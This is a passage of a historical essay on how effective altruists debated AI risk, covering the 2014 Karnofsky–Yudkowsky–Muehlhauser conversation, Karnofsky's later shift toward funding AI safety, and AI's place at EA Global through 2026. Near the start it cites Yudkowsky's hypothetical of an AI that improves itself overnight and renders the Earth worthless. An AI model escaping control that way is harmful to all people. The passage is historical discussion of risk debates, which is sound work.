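They could not agree about AI. Yudkowsky drew a path that forked into "business as usual" and "something weird happens". On the first branch, humanity reaches the stars through ordinary growth, so the main task is to keep growth going, and fighting malaria may be a reasonable way to help. He thought both success and disaster would probably involve something weird. In his example, the whole world reaches rich-country living standards, and then one night an AI starts improving itself and by the next day has turned the Earth into something worthless.

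Karnofsky didn't quite hold the view Yudkowsky had attributed to him. He redrew the path as a series of steps and said one of them would probably be human-level AI. Both men expected a break with the present, but they disagreed about whether anyone could foresee it well enough to plan for it. Karnofsky said people had a very bad record of "visualizing where it's all going" but a very good one of simply doing good. Muehlhauser thought it was possible to list the likely disruptions and know enough about each to choose between them. Karnofsky called this their main disagreement.

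It even affected whether they welcomed economic growth. MIRI worried that extra money would speed up AI development more than safety research, because many teams can work on building AI at once, while safety researchers mostly have to work one step at a time. For example, if AI would take 40 years and safety 30, and faster growth cut these to 20 and 25 (invented figures), safety would be ready five years late instead of ten years early. Yudkowsky admitted that he felt uncomfortable even considering that growth might be bad, and MIRI described the two men as much less sure of this argument than of their other claims about AI.

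Karnofsky compared growth to a giant wave worth pushing, and MIRI's concern to a single fish carried along by it. He argued that if more people work on protective technologies than on dangerous ones, faster progress leaves less time for "the bad guys to get lucky". Yudkowsky replied that people don't pay for protection until something has gone badly wrong, and that if technology moves faster, the first accident will be worse and the next will follow sooner. Karnofsky said he would think about that.

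He also thought that human-level AI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to be good. Yudkowsky asked whether they disagreed only because they pictured AI differently, and Karnofsky said that was possible.

### Where they were closer than they seemed

Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on risks such as bioterrorism and AI. Karnofsky said it was less than Good Ventures had, and that existential risk was underfunded. So he already considered the cause promising before *Superintelligence* came out.

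He objected to the way people argued for it. When he criticised MIRI, its supporters would answer "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and that ended the conversation. They also cited Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which concludes that reducing existential risk should come first but doesn't address whether other people are already doing enough about it. Yudkowsky reread the paper over lunch. He thought everything in it was correct, but he could see why they would all now want a caveat that charities focused directly on existential risk might not be the best way to reduce it.

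Both sides rejected multiplying a huge payoff by a tiny probability, but they disagreed about what to do instead. Karnofsky gave competing models of the world closer to equal weight, so that the one with the largest payoff wouldn't automatically determine the decision. Yudkowsky objected with the example of a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. Each ticket costs other people $10 on average, yet someone who gives unlikely outcomes too little weight would keep buying them. Karnofsky answered that he treated well-founded probabilities differently from guesses. That would allow him to refuse the ticket, whose odds are known, and still discount a speculative estimate about the galaxy.

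Muehlhauser also said that if the Against Malaria Foundation ever proved important to the galaxy's long-run future, it would be because the charity had helped GiveWell. Karnofsky said this was part of his own view. GiveWell had started in areas with available data, partly so that people would listen to it.

Yudkowsky added that if he suddenly controlled GiveWell, he wouldn't devote it entirely to existential risk. He would put the subject about three links deep on the website and try to have new effective altruists "funneled" more strongly towards it. This hypothetical plan resembles what a critic alleged after the Google conference, that new recruits were being steered towards existential risk.

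### What they left unresolved

Karnofsky was still unsure whether creating a vast number of new lives was worth anything like saving that many. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. He very much wanted the dirt cleaned off, but thought making the painting bigger might be worth less and less after some point. Yudkowsky suggested that removing a chemical that causes heart attacks also makes the painting bigger, because it only gives people longer lives. Karnofsky wasn't persuaded, and said thought experiments rarely changed his mind.

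They didn't settle whether humanity was likely to colonise the stars either. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser thought it would happen by default if things went moderately well. Karnofsky suspected that most technically minded people would disagree, which a survey could have checked, and said he would easily change his mind if they agreed.

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser continued their discussion by email, as Muehlhauser (2014) announced in February 2014 in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky about Future-Oriented Philanthropy*. In the edited exchange (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, 2014), Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about the value of the far future. He said his own reason was that he had found his view hard to explain in the terms people used when they asked about it, not that he was protecting GiveWell's image.

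### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once been sceptical of supporting work on AI risk and effective altruism organisations but now advocated it. By then he was helping to decide how the Open Philanthropy Project spent its money, so his change of mind mattered a great deal to both.

He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had known about MIRI's ideas since 2007 but held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, which he took to mean that experts had a strong counterargument they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that advanced AI could be a "tool" rather than an "agent", as a route planner can show you the best way home without driving the car.

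Karnofsky then looked for the experts' counterargument for several years and didn't find it. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in MIRI's questions but had no definite reason to dismiss them. GiveWell began a brief investigation in January 2014, the same month as the conversation with MIRI. In February its staff interviewed Stuart Russell, as GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records. By June Karnofsky guessed that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

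Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" came from the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed it beforehand, thought it made much the same case as MIRI, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky thought the critics' arguments were weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 then convinced him that there was no strong hidden counterargument. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, which made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

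Karnofsky mentions neither the EA Summit nor EA Global in the essay, although he had spoken at both. The only conferences he mentions are the 2011 Singularity Summit, which he attended while getting to know the community, and the one in Puerto Rico. Since he listed even minor influences, such as sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, he probably didn't think either EA event had changed his mind, though he might have forgotten them.

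He did credit the January 2014 conversation with helping to persuade him that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute seldom relied on Pascal's mugging. They generally expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. This made him more willing to trust the community's reasoning, and therefore more open to its views on AI.

The 2013 summit may therefore have helped a little, indirectly, by shaping what Yudkowsky wanted to ask in the later conversation that changed Karnofsky's view of MIRI. But the two sides were already meeting for other reasons, and would probably have had much the same argument without the summit. Otherwise, the meetings gave Karnofsky time with people he was getting to know anyway. He attributed his warmer opinion of effective altruists to his move to San Francisco, visits to Britain in 2014 and 2015, and the donors and job candidates the community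 had sent him. He also found that his own research kept leading him to causes they already favoured, such as farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics.

### Hires, grants and careers

When GiveWell published its overview of AI risk in August 2015, Muehlhauser was working there as an analyst, and Steinhardt and Amodei were scientific advisers. GiveWell had contacted senior computer scientists, looking for a sophisticated case against preparing for the danger, and found most of the arguments unconvincing. It remained unsure how fast AI would improve, since chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Amodei had also alerted it to another risk, that nuclear deterrence could become less stable if one country expected another to automate its military strategy.

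Karnofsky wrote early in 2016 that GiveWell's offshoot, the Open Philanthropy Project, would make AI risk a major priority and place a larger "bet" on it that year than on its other causes.

All of this happened after the summits, but nobody involved has said that the summits led to it. Karnofsky already knew Steinhardt and Amodei well enough in 2013 to complain about MIRI with them. Muehlhauser joined GiveWell after a long series of discussions with Karnofsky. The Open Philanthropy Project also hired Daniel Dewey in 2015 to survey the field of AI risk. Dewey moderated the panel at Google, but he had also attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Karnofsky connected the survey with the grants that followed it.

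Participants' own claims are much more modest. Charity Science's hire after the Google conference is the only specific job that anyone seems to have credited to the 2015 events, and that report is second-hand. The person who later worked with many of the people in the Melbourne photograph called the conference "hugely influential" in a comment under *10 years of EA Global*. This account is first-hand, but the commenter didn't say what the work was or whether it was related to AI.

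Julia Wise, who now works on community health at CEA, remembered someone at the first EA Global describing a future with local groups all over the world. At a conference in São Paulo in 2025, she saw a map of such groups that looked much like what they had hoped for. She didn't say the talk had produced them. Dylan Matthews recalled that the three AI people he met at Google were already betting their careers on the subject. No one appears to have attributed a grant to any of the meetings.

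CEA staff can trace the effects of later conferences more closely. Angelina Li volunteered at one in 2017, and Amy Labenz noted that she had done well. Five years later, Labenz asked Li to consider joining her team. Li then put the Shrimp Welfare Project on a panel in London in 2022. Rob Wiblin later interviewed the charity for a podcast, and the charity began to attract much more attention. These stories make it more plausible that the early events had unrecorded effects, especially since the effect of Li's volunteering took five years to show.

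CEA also reports that attendees have made over 155,000 "meaningful connections" at EA Global, or nearly nine each, and rate the conferences as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. But people who choose to attend a conference are likely to think well of it, and the figures start in 2018, so they don't cover 2015.

### AI at EA Global in 2025 and 2026

The London conference of June 2025 had 1,596 attendees, about four times as many as the one at Google. The programme lead called it the biggest EA Global so far (Harling 2025, *RobertHarling's Quick takes*). In the closing session, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed effective altruism's relationship to AI safety. According to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), more than 400 people came and some had to stand. That was roughly the attendance of the whole Google conference, but only about a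 quarter of the London attendees, and many may have come because it was the closing session, whatever the subject. Other highlights included panellists discussing insect farming and a talk about a model of digital consciousness.

The labels that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gives its conferences don't reliably show what the conferences cover. *EA Global* (2025) lists "AI safety & policy" as the only cause area for the New York conference in October 2025, although the description below it also mentions global health and animal welfare. Another CEA listing for the same conference has thirteen headings, starting with AI safety. CEA also employs someone to lead a programme of AI events, which suggests that the subject now needs more room than EA Global gives it.

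For 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Upcoming conferences* announced EA Global in San Francisco in February and London in May. The Centre's later calendar adds New York on 16–18 October. The organisers don't seem to have published a breakdown of sessions or attendees by cause for either year. AI is clearly prominent, but without those figures nobody can compare its share with the 8% of sessions on existential risk in 2015.
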